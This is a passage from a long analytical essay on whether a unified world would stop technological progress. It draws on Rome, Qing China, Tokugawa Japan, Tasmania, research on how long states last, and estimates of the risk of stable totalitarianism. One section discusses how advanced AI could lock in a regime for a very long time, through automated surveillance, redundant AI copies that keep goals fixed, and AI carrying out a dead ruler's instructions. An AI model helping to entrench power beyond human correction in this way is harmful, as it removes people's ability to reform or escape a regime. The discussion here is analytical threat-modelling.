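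The experiment only partly fits Mokyr's argument, because it limited the flow of information, while he wants ideas to travel freely between states with different laws. If Derex and Boyd are right, the free flow of ideas could lead even separate states to converge on one approach. World rules that required everyone to use the best method known at the time would make this compulsory.

### Duplicated work and the technological frontier

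A united world could also save resources, since rival states may each solve the same problem and each keep an army. Lagerlof (2014), in *Population, technology and fragmentation*, points out that the technological leaders used to be empires, although the Industrial Revolution began in fragmented Europe. In his model, either a unified or a fragmented region can lead. A unified region has the advantage of scale, while competing states waste money on armies but have stronger reasons to invest in new techniques.

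Unity did spare China some of these burdens. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that centralisation brought lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but left the country more vulnerable to occasional disasters. Europe had more wars, but China had the most devastating ones before modern times. By Kremer's figures, China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests. A world state would face no foreign invaders, but it could still have a civil war, and a serious policy mistake would affect everyone.

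States can also be too small. Koyama notes that the city-states of classical Greece and medieval Italy prospered but later could not afford their own defence. He thinks Europe was unusual in producing many medium-sized states.

Whether duplicated research is wasteful depends on how much people already know. Frey distinguishes between catching up, when a country adopts techniques that others have already developed, and working at the technological frontier, where nobody knows what will succeed. Central bureaucracies can be good at catching up because the goal is clear. Decentralised systems do better at the frontier because they can try several approaches at once. In the Chicago Booth interview *Ship in a bottle*, Frey compares this to an investor who cannot tell which early technology will catch on and so prefers to back several.

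Frey finds the same pattern in several countries. The Soviet Union grew quickly and then stagnated as computers spread. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones because firms coordinated closely with their suppliers, but the same arrangements kept out newcomers when software became more important. Western Europe grew by adopting American mass production and slowed once it had used up the backlog of American techniques in the 1970s. The Soviet case is the most doubtful. *Freedom and the Future*, a review of Frey's book in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that the early growth figures consist mostly of Communist Party claims.

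Frey expects centralisation to hold back artificial intelligence too, but part of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, which suggested that a few giant developers would not produce the next breakthroughs just by building larger models. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far higher. A few large companies can evidently make rapid progress, although they compete with one another and no single authority directs their research.

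Frey's distinction supports Mokyr's argument, because a unified world would have no society more advanced than itself to imitate. Its leading industries would always be at the technological frontier, where central control does the most harm. But many of its regions would start far behind the richest ones, and central management might help them catch up for decades. Average incomes could keep rising during that time, so people might not notice that innovation at the frontier had stopped.

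## Who would reopen a stagnant world with no outside power

If innovation stopped and people did not notice, they might find out from an outside power, a society beyond the regime's reach that can compete with it, trade with it, conquer it or supply it with new techniques. In his Reason essay, Mokyr credits non-citizens beyond the frontier with rescuing Rome from "complete stasis", and the Opium Wars with giving Qing China a rude awakening. Foreigners also reopened Tokugawa Japan, another of his examples.

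These cases support Mokyr's argument only if each society really was stagnant and would probably have stayed so without the outsiders.

### Rome

The Romans stayed in contact with the outside world, trading with India and fighting the Parthian and then the Persian empire for centuries. But a single emperor ruled everything inside the frontier, from Britain to Syria, and Gibbon described this world as a prison for the emperor's enemies.

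Mokyr does not say which outsiders he has in mind, but the obvious candidates came as conquerors. In the fifth century, Goths, Vandals, Franks and others took over Rome's western provinces. In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues from archaeological finds that western living standards then fell sharply for two centuries, for kings as well as peasants. He finds that entire industries and trading networks disappeared, that Britain lost some basic skills, and that the cheap, well-made pottery common under the Romans became rare or vanished. He was arguing against historians who see the change as slow and mostly painless.

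Any benefit came more than a thousand years later, with modern economic growth. Scheidel thinks this growth also required that no similar empire replace Rome. The eastern emperor Justinian tried to recover the west in the sixth century, but Koyama notes that plague and new invasions soon undid his conquests. China's Han empire had also collapsed, but the Sui dynasty reunified the country in the same century. If Scheidel is right, Rome's invaders helped innovation by breaking up a single authority that nobody restored. They did not have to bring better techniques, and a civil war might have had the same effect.

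Rome was also less stagnant than Mokyr suggests. Most twentieth-century historians shared his low opinion of Roman technology, but Flohr (2021), in *Innovation and invention*, reports that this consensus has been crumbling since the 1980s. Glass-blowing spread quickly through the Roman world and changed what people had in their homes. Concrete made construction cheaper and let engineers build harbours on open coasts. Roman miners in Spain and Britain released large amounts of water to wash away soil and expose the ore. Several ancient authors mention people presenting inventions to the emperor, apparently in the hope of a reward, so the story of Tiberius and the glassmaker does not represent all imperial policy. Flohr (2016), in *Innovation and Society in the Roman World*, argues that Roman rule helped make innovation possible by integrating the Mediterranean.

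Mokyr could reply that many of the basic inventions came before the empire. According to Flohr, builders in Italy were using concrete by the mid-second century BC, Hellenistic engineers had devised the water-lifting machines that Roman mines used, and glass-blowing began in the Levant in the mid-first century BC. Augustus became the first emperor only in 27 BC. The empire may have been better at spreading techniques than at inventing them, though people in the imperial period also developed the codex, a book with pages instead of a scroll, and later used water power to saw stone.

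The invaders may not have ended a period of stagnation. Flohr's *Growth and change?* describes an unsettled dispute over why Roman growth stopped. Some scholars think the population reached the limits of the land, while others blame plague, invasion and political turmoil. If the second group is right, outsiders helped to end Roman growth.

The absence of a Roman industrial revolution also does not show that political unity prevented one. The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* summarises the historian Bret Devereaux's view that Britain industrialised by a very specific route. Unlike Rome, Britain had a need to pump water out of coal mines and a large textile industry ready to use steam power.

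### Qing China

The Qing government restricted foreign contact more deliberately. From 1757, it confined European sea trade to the port of Guangzhou, where foreigners had to deal with licensed merchants. In 1793, the Qianlong emperor rejected a British request for wider trade and told George III that China had no need of British manufactures. At home, as Koyama notes, Qing officials persecuted scholars in "literary inquisitions", and after 1683 the dynasty had no serious Chinese rival.

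Britain forced China open by war. Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Guangzhou in 1839, and by 1842 the British had defeated the Qing with the help of steam-powered warships. The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five ports. Britain and France fought a second war against China from 1856 to 1860 and won further concessions.

China's recovery was slow. Qing officials started building modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, about twenty years after the first defeat. The government kept its traditional civil service examinations until 1905, and sustained rapid growth began only in the late 1970s. In the meantime, the country suffered widespread opium addiction, foreign invasions and the Taiping civil war of 1850 to 1864, in which at least 20 million people died. The Taiping war had many domestic causes, so its deaths can't all be attributed to reopening.

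Foreigners had conquered China before without any such effect. The Mongols did so in the thirteenth century and the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, in the seventeenth, and both largely kept the empire's system of government. It seems that an outsider can end technological stagnation only if it has better techniques or breaks up the state it conquers.

"Stagnation" is also a misleading word for much of the Qing period. Koyama puts the population at about 150 million in 1700, and by 1850 it had passed 400 million. Economic historians disagree about when living standards in China fell behind those in western Europe. Scholars of the "California school" date this to the late eighteenth century, while Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors think Europe began to pull ahead much earlier. Koyama thinks societies like imperial China could have long bursts of growth from trade and expanding towns,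 but were unlikely on their own to reach sustained growth from innovation.

This supports a weaker version of Mokyr's claim, in which China kept growing but its technology advanced too slowly. The slowness is obvious only in comparison with Europe. An official who knew only China could have taken the growing population and busy markets as signs that all was well. In a unified world, everyone would likewise have no outside power to compare themselves with.

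### Tokugawa Japan

Japan reopened much faster. In the 1630s, the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power in 1603, banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, made returning punishable by death, and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641, the only Europeans allowed to trade were the Dutch, whom the shoguns confined to Dejima, an artificial island at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and some trade continued with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands.

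The shoguns also controlled firearms. Portuguese traders had brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa ended the civil wars, they licensed gunsmiths and bought few new weapons. Villagers kept large numbers of guns to drive wild boar from their crops, contrary to a popular account that Japan "gave up the gun", but the Japanese mostly stopped improving them. In 1850, they still relied on matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned about 150 years earlier. A government with no wars to fight and no rivals nearby had little reason to replace them, much as Mokyr's argument implies.

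In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter demanding relations. He came back with a larger squadron early in 1854, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports to American ships. A treaty of 1858 allowed general trade but limited Japan's tariffs and exempted Americans from Japanese courts. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. Opponents of the shogunate overthrew it in 1868, and the civil war that followed killed several thousand people. By 1872, Japan had its first railway. Perry had only threatened force, and Japan's opening killed far fewer people than the fall of Rome or the opening of China.

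Japan was already changing before Perry arrived in 1853. In 1720, the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books, and Japanese scholars developed a field they called *rangaku*, or "Dutch learning". A group of physicians published a translation of a European anatomy text in 1774, and the shogunate opened its own translation office in 1811. The country's domains, which were territories run largely by their own lords, also carried out reforms. In 1850, engineers in the domain of Saga followed a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

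But these changes also depended on outsiders. The manual came through Dejima. Saga helped guard Nagasaki, where a British warship had forced its way into the harbour in 1808. News of China's defeat in the Opium War had also alarmed the Japanese authorities. A Russian squadron on a mission similar to Perry's reached Nagasaki only a month after he first appeared, so Japan might well have reopened without him, though probably more slowly. It is much harder to see how Japan would have acquired steam engines and modern artillery by 1870 if there had been no foreign countries.

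The Japanese case also suggests that an outside power can help without conquering anyone. Only a few Dutchmen lived on Dejima at any time, but through them Japanese scholars could learn about discoveries made across Europe.

### Tasmania

Rome, China and Japan all had foreign contacts. Tasmania, one of the regions in Kremer's comparison, came closest to having none. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and after rising seas cut it off, they encountered no outside power until Europeans arrived in modern times.

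When Europeans reached Tasmania, its roughly 4,000 people had a toolkit of about two dozen items. Across the strait, 200 kilometres away, Aboriginal Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had once had some of the missing skills and lost them. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools and fish bones then disappear from the record.

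Henrich, an anthropologist, explains the losses with a model of learning. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, typically by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a lucky few do better. If N people are learning the skill, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

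−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With more learners, the best one is likely to be more skilled, which gives the next generation a better person to copy. The skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it decays.

If α is eight times β for making bone tools, the skill needs about 1,670 learners to survive, so a group of 4,000 would improve it and a group of 800 would gradually lose it. Henrich estimates 800 for Tasmania, excluding children, older people and, because men and women did different work, one sex. A simpler skill, with α seven times β, needs only about 620 learners. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished. It also explains why an occasional reinvention would not have lasted, since the next generation would have begun to lose it again.

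Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their cold, maritime climate. Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate but had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, and the Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets and waterproof shelters. Under the model, the hardest skills should have been lost first. Vaesen and colleagues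 also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that if everyone did so, the effect of population size would disappear. They count eight studies that tested population size against other possible causes of complex toolkits, and only two found that it mattered.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. Such learning slows the gain or loss of a skill, but the threshold stays the same as long as people sometimes copy the most skilled. They add that population should be measured by how many people share information, including with neighbouring groups, rather than by a census. They cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better, but other experiments have not found this advantage. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural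 evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the designs of earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations when each person saw one earlier participant's designs, but not when each saw those of two or four, possibly because there were too many to remember.

The objection about bone points is serious, and a broad decline in Tasmanian skills remains unproven. But isolation was a disadvantage even if no such decline occurred. Whether the Tasmanians lost nets and spear-throwers or never had them, people across the strait used such tools and no one could bring them over.

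Outsiders finally came to Tasmania to stay when Britain colonised it in 1803. Within about thirty years, disease, dispossession and killing had reduced the Aboriginal population to a few hundred, though their descendants live there today. *Living Naked in the Cold* links the rapid demise of this and two other hunter-gatherer cultures after European discovery to upheavals in the land they lived on. In eastern Tasmania, for example, the forested area fell by about 60 per cent between 1803 and 1964 as sheep farming expanded.

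### Why a world of billions differs

A unified world would be as isolated as Tasmania but have about two million times as many people. By Henrich's formula, 800 learners can sustain skills for which α is up to about 7 times β, and a billion learners could sustain skills for which it is up to about 21 times β. Books, videos and precise machine tools also make copying more accurate, which reduces α. A modern world is therefore very unlikely to lose its technology in the way Henrich describes.

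Individual skills are more vulnerable, because N is only the number of people learning a particular skill. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for its nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, the old staff had left and the records were incomplete, so engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning how to make it. They succeeded, but they had a large budget and official permission.

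A population of billions also gives no protection against a decision to abandon a technique. *Technological rejection in regions of early gold innovation revealed by geospatial analysis* describes an ancient example from the South Caucasus, where people in one region largely stopped working gold. They still had access to deposits, their population was growing and their other metalworking was advancing. The study concludes that they rejected goldwork for social reasons, particularly its association with extreme hierarchy. Goldworking continued elsewhere, but a worldwide ban would leave nobody practising the skill. If the ban lasted for generations, N for that skill would fall to zero however many people were alive. Written instructions would survive, but some practical knowledge would be lost.

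### What could stand in for an outsider

A library could replace part of what Dejima gave Japan. If a regime banned a technology but kept the old manuals, later engineers could learn from them, as engineers in Saga did from a Dutch book. But the library would contain only what people knew when the ban began, whereas the Dutch kept bringing new books. It also could not put pressure on a government that was content to leave it unread.

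A territory that the world government did not police would be closer to a real outside power, but it would have to be large enough to innovate and either remote enough or well enough defended to be left alone. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean, have almost no contact with the rest of the world, and India forbids outsiders to visit them. They are too few to threaten anyone, which is why they keep their independence and also why they could not reopen a stagnant world. A territory with enough people and industry to advance on its own would be much more useful, but a world government would have a strong motive to bring it under control.

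Settlements in space might eventually meet both conditions. A journey to Mars takes more than six months with current rockets, so an invasion would be slow and expensive, but a radio message takes at most about 22 minutes. Settlers could send new designs to Earth, much as printers in Leiden published Galileo, and people on Earth would see from the settlers' success what they were missing.

For a long time, though, a settlement would rely on Earth for equipment and spare parts, and a government on Earth could refuse to supply settlers who disobeyed. The settlers would also be few, so they might struggle to maintain the skills they had brought, let alone add to them. Settlements around other stars would be harder to control, but even a message from the nearest one would take more than four years, and help in person could take centuries. If the settlers had advanced far beyond Earth by then,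 they might treat its people as badly as the British treated the Tasmanians.

No space settlement could support itself with today's technology, so founding an independent one would require much more progress. If a world government turned against innovation first, no such settlement would ever exist.

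## Could a stagnant world recover from within

Without an outside power, a stagnant world would have to reopen by itself. Mokyr's argument assumes that it never would.

### Long stagnation and permanent stagnation

A simple model with two states, open and closed, helps distinguish a long stagnation from a permanent one. In a closed world, a single authority or a common rule blocks innovation everywhere. Suppose a closed world reopens at a constant rate of b per century. The average closed spell lasts 1/b centuries, and the chance that a spell lasts longer than t centuries is e^(−bt). The model is only an illustration, and the values of b in the table are invented.

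| Reopening rate (b) | Average closed spell | Chance that a spell lasts over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 century | almost 0% |
| 0.25 | 4 centuries | 8% |
| 0.05 | 20 centuries | 61% |
| 0.01 | 100 centuries | 90% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the world eventually reopens if humanity survives long enough. Stagnation can be permanent only if b is zero or falls quickly towards zero. If b starts at 0.25 and halves every century, the world has about a 61 per cent chance of never reopening. If b falls more slowly, as 0.25 divided by one plus the number of centuries elapsed, the world is certain to reopen, though almost a third of closed spells last over 10,000 years.

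A world that reopens can also close again. In the earlier example, a unified world had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against innovation, so it would stay open for about a century on average. If b were 0.25, closed periods would average four centuries, and the world would be open a fifth of the time. Technology could still advance in bursts, as long as people in each open period could learn from the records of the previous one.

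A temporary closure becomes permanent if a disaster kills everyone before the closure ends. If such disasters occur at a rate of d per century, the chance of this is d/(b + d). With d at 0.01, that is about 4 per cent when b is 0.25 but 50 per cent when b is 0.01. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in a 2022 80,000 Hours profile of the subject, therefore counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if entering it destroyed almost all of humanity's potential, even if escape is possible. If humanity's chances are intact when the dystopia ends, he calls it a "dark age".

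### Ways out of a closed regime

Closed regimes have often changed course after a leader died. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death in 1953, and after Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy. Both men's successors had served under them for years before abandoning many of their policies. A change of leader matters less when a policy does not depend on one person. If most voters in a democratic world state supported a ban on some technology, the ban could survive dozens of elections.

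A regime can also split while its leader is alive. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models a state as factions that each decide whether to accept their position or attempt a rebellion that requires sacrifice. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can set off a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model against, so they checked only how its results changed with their assumptions.

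Some regimes prevent such splits. *Political science meets physical science* cites Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who found that autocracies founded through revolution, such as communist regimes and Iran, last unusually long. The revolution unites the new elite, which then destroys its rivals and breaks up any organisation that could coordinate resistance.

Ordinary people may not be able to force a change by themselves. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that public opinion decides policy even under a dictator, because a dictator who ignores it will be overthrown. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, replies in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007) that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline dictators. If Caplan is right, a world dictatorship could keep a ban on innovation long after most people came to oppose it.

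Secession would do more for innovators than a change of leader. A single region that broke away and stayed independent would give them somewhere to go, and the rest of the world would face an outside power. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states, most of which left with little fighting because the central government was too weak and divided to stop them. The American government was strong enough to fight the secession of 1861, and it won. Secession is therefore most likely to succeed when the central government is already weak or divided for some other reason.

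Economic failure can persuade a government to reform. But Soviet and Chinese reformers could see that other countries were richer, and they could copy foreign methods. Officials in a unified world would have no other country to compare theirs with or learn from. They would still notice a food shortage or unpaid soldiers, but they might respond by tightening control.

If nobody reforms the regime, it may simply collapse.

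### How long states have lasted

The best evidence on how often states end comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). It applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Its main dataset, MOROS, covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second, Seshat, covers 291 polities (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). In both, the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries after a state formed and then stayed about level.

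This is stronger evidence of ageing than it may seem, because fragile states tend to fall early and leave the sturdier ones behind, which by itself would make the measured risk decline with age. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found the same risk at every age, but it covered only 42 empires. For modern African polities, *Cliophysics* describes a third pattern, common among the more fragile countries, in which the risk starts high, drops and levels off, then rises again.

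The three studies disagree about young states, but none suggests that a state's risk of ending falls towards zero as it gets older. That is evidence against permanent stagnation, at least under governments like those of the past. Stagnation could still last a very long time, because a few states can survive for many centuries even if the risk stays constant.

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and his colleagues suggest that states lose resilience through environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. All of these could happen in a world state. If Scheffer's group is right, older states should also recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo societies of what is now the American Southwest fit this prediction. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery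 was slower than the one before. But Scheffer told the university's magazine, Resource, that most premodern states left no data good enough to test the idea (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023).

Scheffer also found that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. A world republic would therefore not necessarily outlast a world monarchy, although the sample does not include modern democracies.

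A state can end without innovation returning. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that a state can end through a complete collapse of political and economic institutions, a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or the replacement of one ruling elite by another. Chinese dynasties over the past two millennia lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, but the next dynasty often restored the same system. A world state could likewise change rulers every few centuries and still leave inventors with no other jurisdiction to move to.

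We can use these findings to estimate b very roughly. If states last two centuries on average, they end at a rate of about 0.5 per century. If half of those endings restored an exit option, b would be 0.25 and the average closed spell would last four centuries. If only one in ten did, b would be 0.05 and the average spell would last twenty centuries. Nobody has measured this fraction, though it affects b as much as the lifespan of states does. Reforms that left the state intact would also raise b, but the dataset does not count them.

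Another reason for caution is that rivals conquered many of the states in the sample, and a world state would have no rivals. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of agrarian states in which 30 per cent collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. But larger states in the model do not last correspondingly longer. All of the largest empires collapse from within, because their elites grow until there are too few good positions for them. New states formed after such a crisis last only about 200 years.

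If the same were true of a world state, the absence of rivals would affect how it ended more than when it ended. But the result depends on a growing agrarian population. A world with low birth rates might not produce the same surplus of ambitious people, although a stagnant economy might also create fewer positions for them. Scheffer himself thinks modern technology and international economic cooperation may make states more stable than they used to be.

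### Caplan's thousand-year regime

Most governments in these samples could not watch all their subjects or control what the next generation of rulers believed. Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers what would happen if a future government could. A totalitarian state demands complete obedience and tries to control every part of life. The main examples did not last long. Hitler's regime fell in less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident that later rulers could learn to avoid.

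His answer depends on succession. To outlive its founder, a totalitarian regime needs its next leaders to believe in it. It could shield them from foreign ideas, but then it would fall dangerously behind countries that were learning from one another. If it lets them study those countries, they find out that people there are richer and freer, and some stop believing in the regime. Rival states therefore weaken a totalitarian regime even if they never attack it. This dilemma would disappear under a totalitarian world government, because there would be no better-run country for future leaders to discover and no rival to fall behind.

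Caplan calls movement towards world government the great political danger. He thinks the technological danger is anything that helps with succession, such as longer lives for dictators or ways of selecting loyal people. He worries that fear of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics could lead governments to unite and adopt mass surveillance.

In the chapter, Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand at 5 per cent, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. The three figures are consistent only if he gives complete unification at most about a 20 per cent chance, assuming that the risk is intermediate if the number of countries falls but stays above one.

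Caplan calls these numbers guesses, and they address a slightly different question from permanent stagnation. A regime that lasts a thousand years could still end. Even with b at 0.25, about 8 per cent of closed spells would last that long. A totalitarian state may also support research, as the Soviet Union did in weapons and spaceflight, while a fairly free world could stagnate under rules that most people like. But Caplan's argument about succession applies to both cases. Officials who have never seen a country prosper under different rules will find it harder to imagine changing their own.

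### Why 80,000 Hours gives a lower figure

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article by Stephen Clare for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk at about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century. Clare multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries to use it to rule permanently, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed.

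Clare expects most attempts at permanent rule to fail because the ruler must solve hard technical problems, defeat resistance at home and abroad, and anticipate social and technical changes over a very long period. The 2022 profile similarly argued against Caplan that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But it described his 5 per cent estimate as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, when he had specified a duration of only a thousand years.

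The two estimates are closer than they look, because a risk of 0.3 per cent per century adds up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, compared with Caplan's 5 per cent. Both are very uncertain. Clare's article first put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a ninetieth of its current figure. David Althaus, who has written about malevolent leaders, responded that his own estimate was considerably higher, though he had not thought much about it and was counting any regime that controlled a significant part of humanity's future.

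Part of Clare's case for a low figure would not apply to a world already united. He expects other countries to work hard to stop a totalitarian superpower, and suggests that some of the nearly $1.2 trillion that NATO members spent on defence in 2023 could count towards that effort. Clare acknowledges that a ruler who captured a world government would face no such opposition, and he calls the prospect deeply worrying.

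### What advanced AI could preserve

According to Clare, external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession have kept every oppressive regime from lasting unchanged for much more than a century. He thinks advanced AI could weaken all three. A state with much better AI than its rivals might dominate them. Automated surveillance could find dissidents before they organised, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. The same technologies could help the opposition, for example through encrypted messages.

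Rulers have already tried to avoid succession by living longer. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions of dollars of state money on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. An AI system could continue to carry out a ruler's instructions after his death, so he would not have to stay alive to avoid succession.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because each generation understands the founders' wishes a little differently. A digital mind could store a detailed record of those wishes, or a copy of a mind that already understood them, and consult it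 whenever a new question arose.

Errors would be rare because computers can compare copies. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given period. If the system restores all three to whatever at least two agree on, it fails only when two or more are corrupted in the same period, a chance of about 3 in a million. Adding more copies in different places would reduce the risk further. The institution could also restart an AI from an earlier version if its goals seemed to be drifting, and test new systems before trusting them. To stay in power, the institution would also need enough economic and military strength to defeat any challenger.

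This could reduce b almost to zero. A dictator's death would no longer cause a succession crisis, an AI workforce would not split into factions if its members shared the same goals, and surveillance could stop a secession before it began. A technological freeze would make the regime safer, since nobody could invent a weapon or means of communication that the regime's designers had not foreseen.

But the argument requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their owners give them. If the systems don't, copying them faithfully would preserve the flaw. Copies that share a flaw also fail together, so the calculation about three copies would not apply. And the regime would have to maintain its chip factories and power plants for as long as it wanted to rule.

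Holden Karnofsky used lock-in as part of his argument, made in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He was relying partly on informal notes by Riedel, and the fuller report came later. That report makes lock-in more plausible, but nobody has tested an institution of this kind for even a decade.

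The same methods could also protect openness. An AI system could enforce a constitution that let every region make its own technology laws, and preserve that rule as reliably as it could a ban. Which rules became permanent would depend on who set the system's goals.

### Decay against competence

The rot that Hanson feared in a world government could cause stagnation, but it would also make the government more likely to fall and restore an exit option. For stagnation to be permanent, a government that is bad at allowing innovation would also have to be very good at staying in power.

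Hanson takes up that possibility in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later post on Overcoming Bias. He thinks a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, because such governments become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and many people would regard a world government as illegitimate. A better method of government could change this. Hanson proposes futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. He now worries that if a world futarchy's goal were to survive as long as possible and keep its residents content in the meantime, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while humanity slowly dwindled towards extinction.

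No country uses futarchy, so the post is speculative, but the danger it describes does not depend on betting markets. Tokugawa Japan kept order for more than 250 years while its firearms barely improved. A government can be good at policing but uninterested in invention, and if it had no rivals, that neglect would not lead to its defeat.

Greater competence could also make reform more likely. A government that measured results accurately might notice that its rules had stopped useful research and change them, which would raise b without a collapse. But it would have to count progress among its goals. If it measured only stability and contentment, a stagnant world could look like a success. Hanson also suggests that a large regional futarchy with a long-term goal incompatible with the collapse of civilisation might be what humanity needs to reach the stars.

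## How national rules converge without a world government

Even without a world government, an inventor may face nearly the same rule in every country. As the earlier model showed, this is more likely when countries copy one another than when each decides for itself. But countries that decide separately may also end up with similar rules, because they look at the same evidence or have the same interests. Those rules are easier for one country to abandon than copied ones.

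### Large markets and vetoes

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia University legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the European Union can spread its standards across the world without treaties or international institutions. She describes two routes. In the de facto Brussels effect, a company that wants European customers follows EU rules, then applies them everywhere because running two systems would cost more. In the de jure effect, foreign governments write similar rules into their own laws.

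Bradford (2021) sets out five conditions for the de facto effect in *The European Union in a globalised world*. The regulating power needs a large consumer market, institutions able to regulate it, and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave the jurisdiction, such as consumers, rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to treat each market differently. When these conditions hold, she says, the stricter regulator prevails.

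For some products, this reverses the logic of the fragmentation thesis. Bayle needed only one country to let him publish, but a company whose product is profitable only if it sells in every large market needs all of them to allow it, so each market that decides independently adds another possible veto. Suppose three large markets each have a 50 per cent chance of blocking a product and decide independently. The chance that all three block it is only 12.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one does, which is enough to stop this company, is 87.5 per cent.

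### Copying, suppliers and standards

Bradford thinks governments copy EU rules partly because they are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries that are short of officials to draft their own. Local companies that already follow EU rules may also lobby for the same law at home. Critics see more coercion. The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that governments adopt the rules to keep market access, regardless of what their citizens want or local conditions require.

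A country that controls an essential input can restrict foreign users even if their own governments disagree. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries then agreed on conditions for selling nuclear technology. AI has similar bottlenecks. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing.

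International standards bodies have a weaker influence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes specifications that nobody has to follow until a law or a customer requires it. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so standards often end up in law. But laws can still differ from the standards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that being certified under ISO's standard for managing AI does not by itself make a company compliant with the EU's AI Act. Only standards that the EU adopts for the purpose will carry a presumption of compliance.

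### Hanson's world elite

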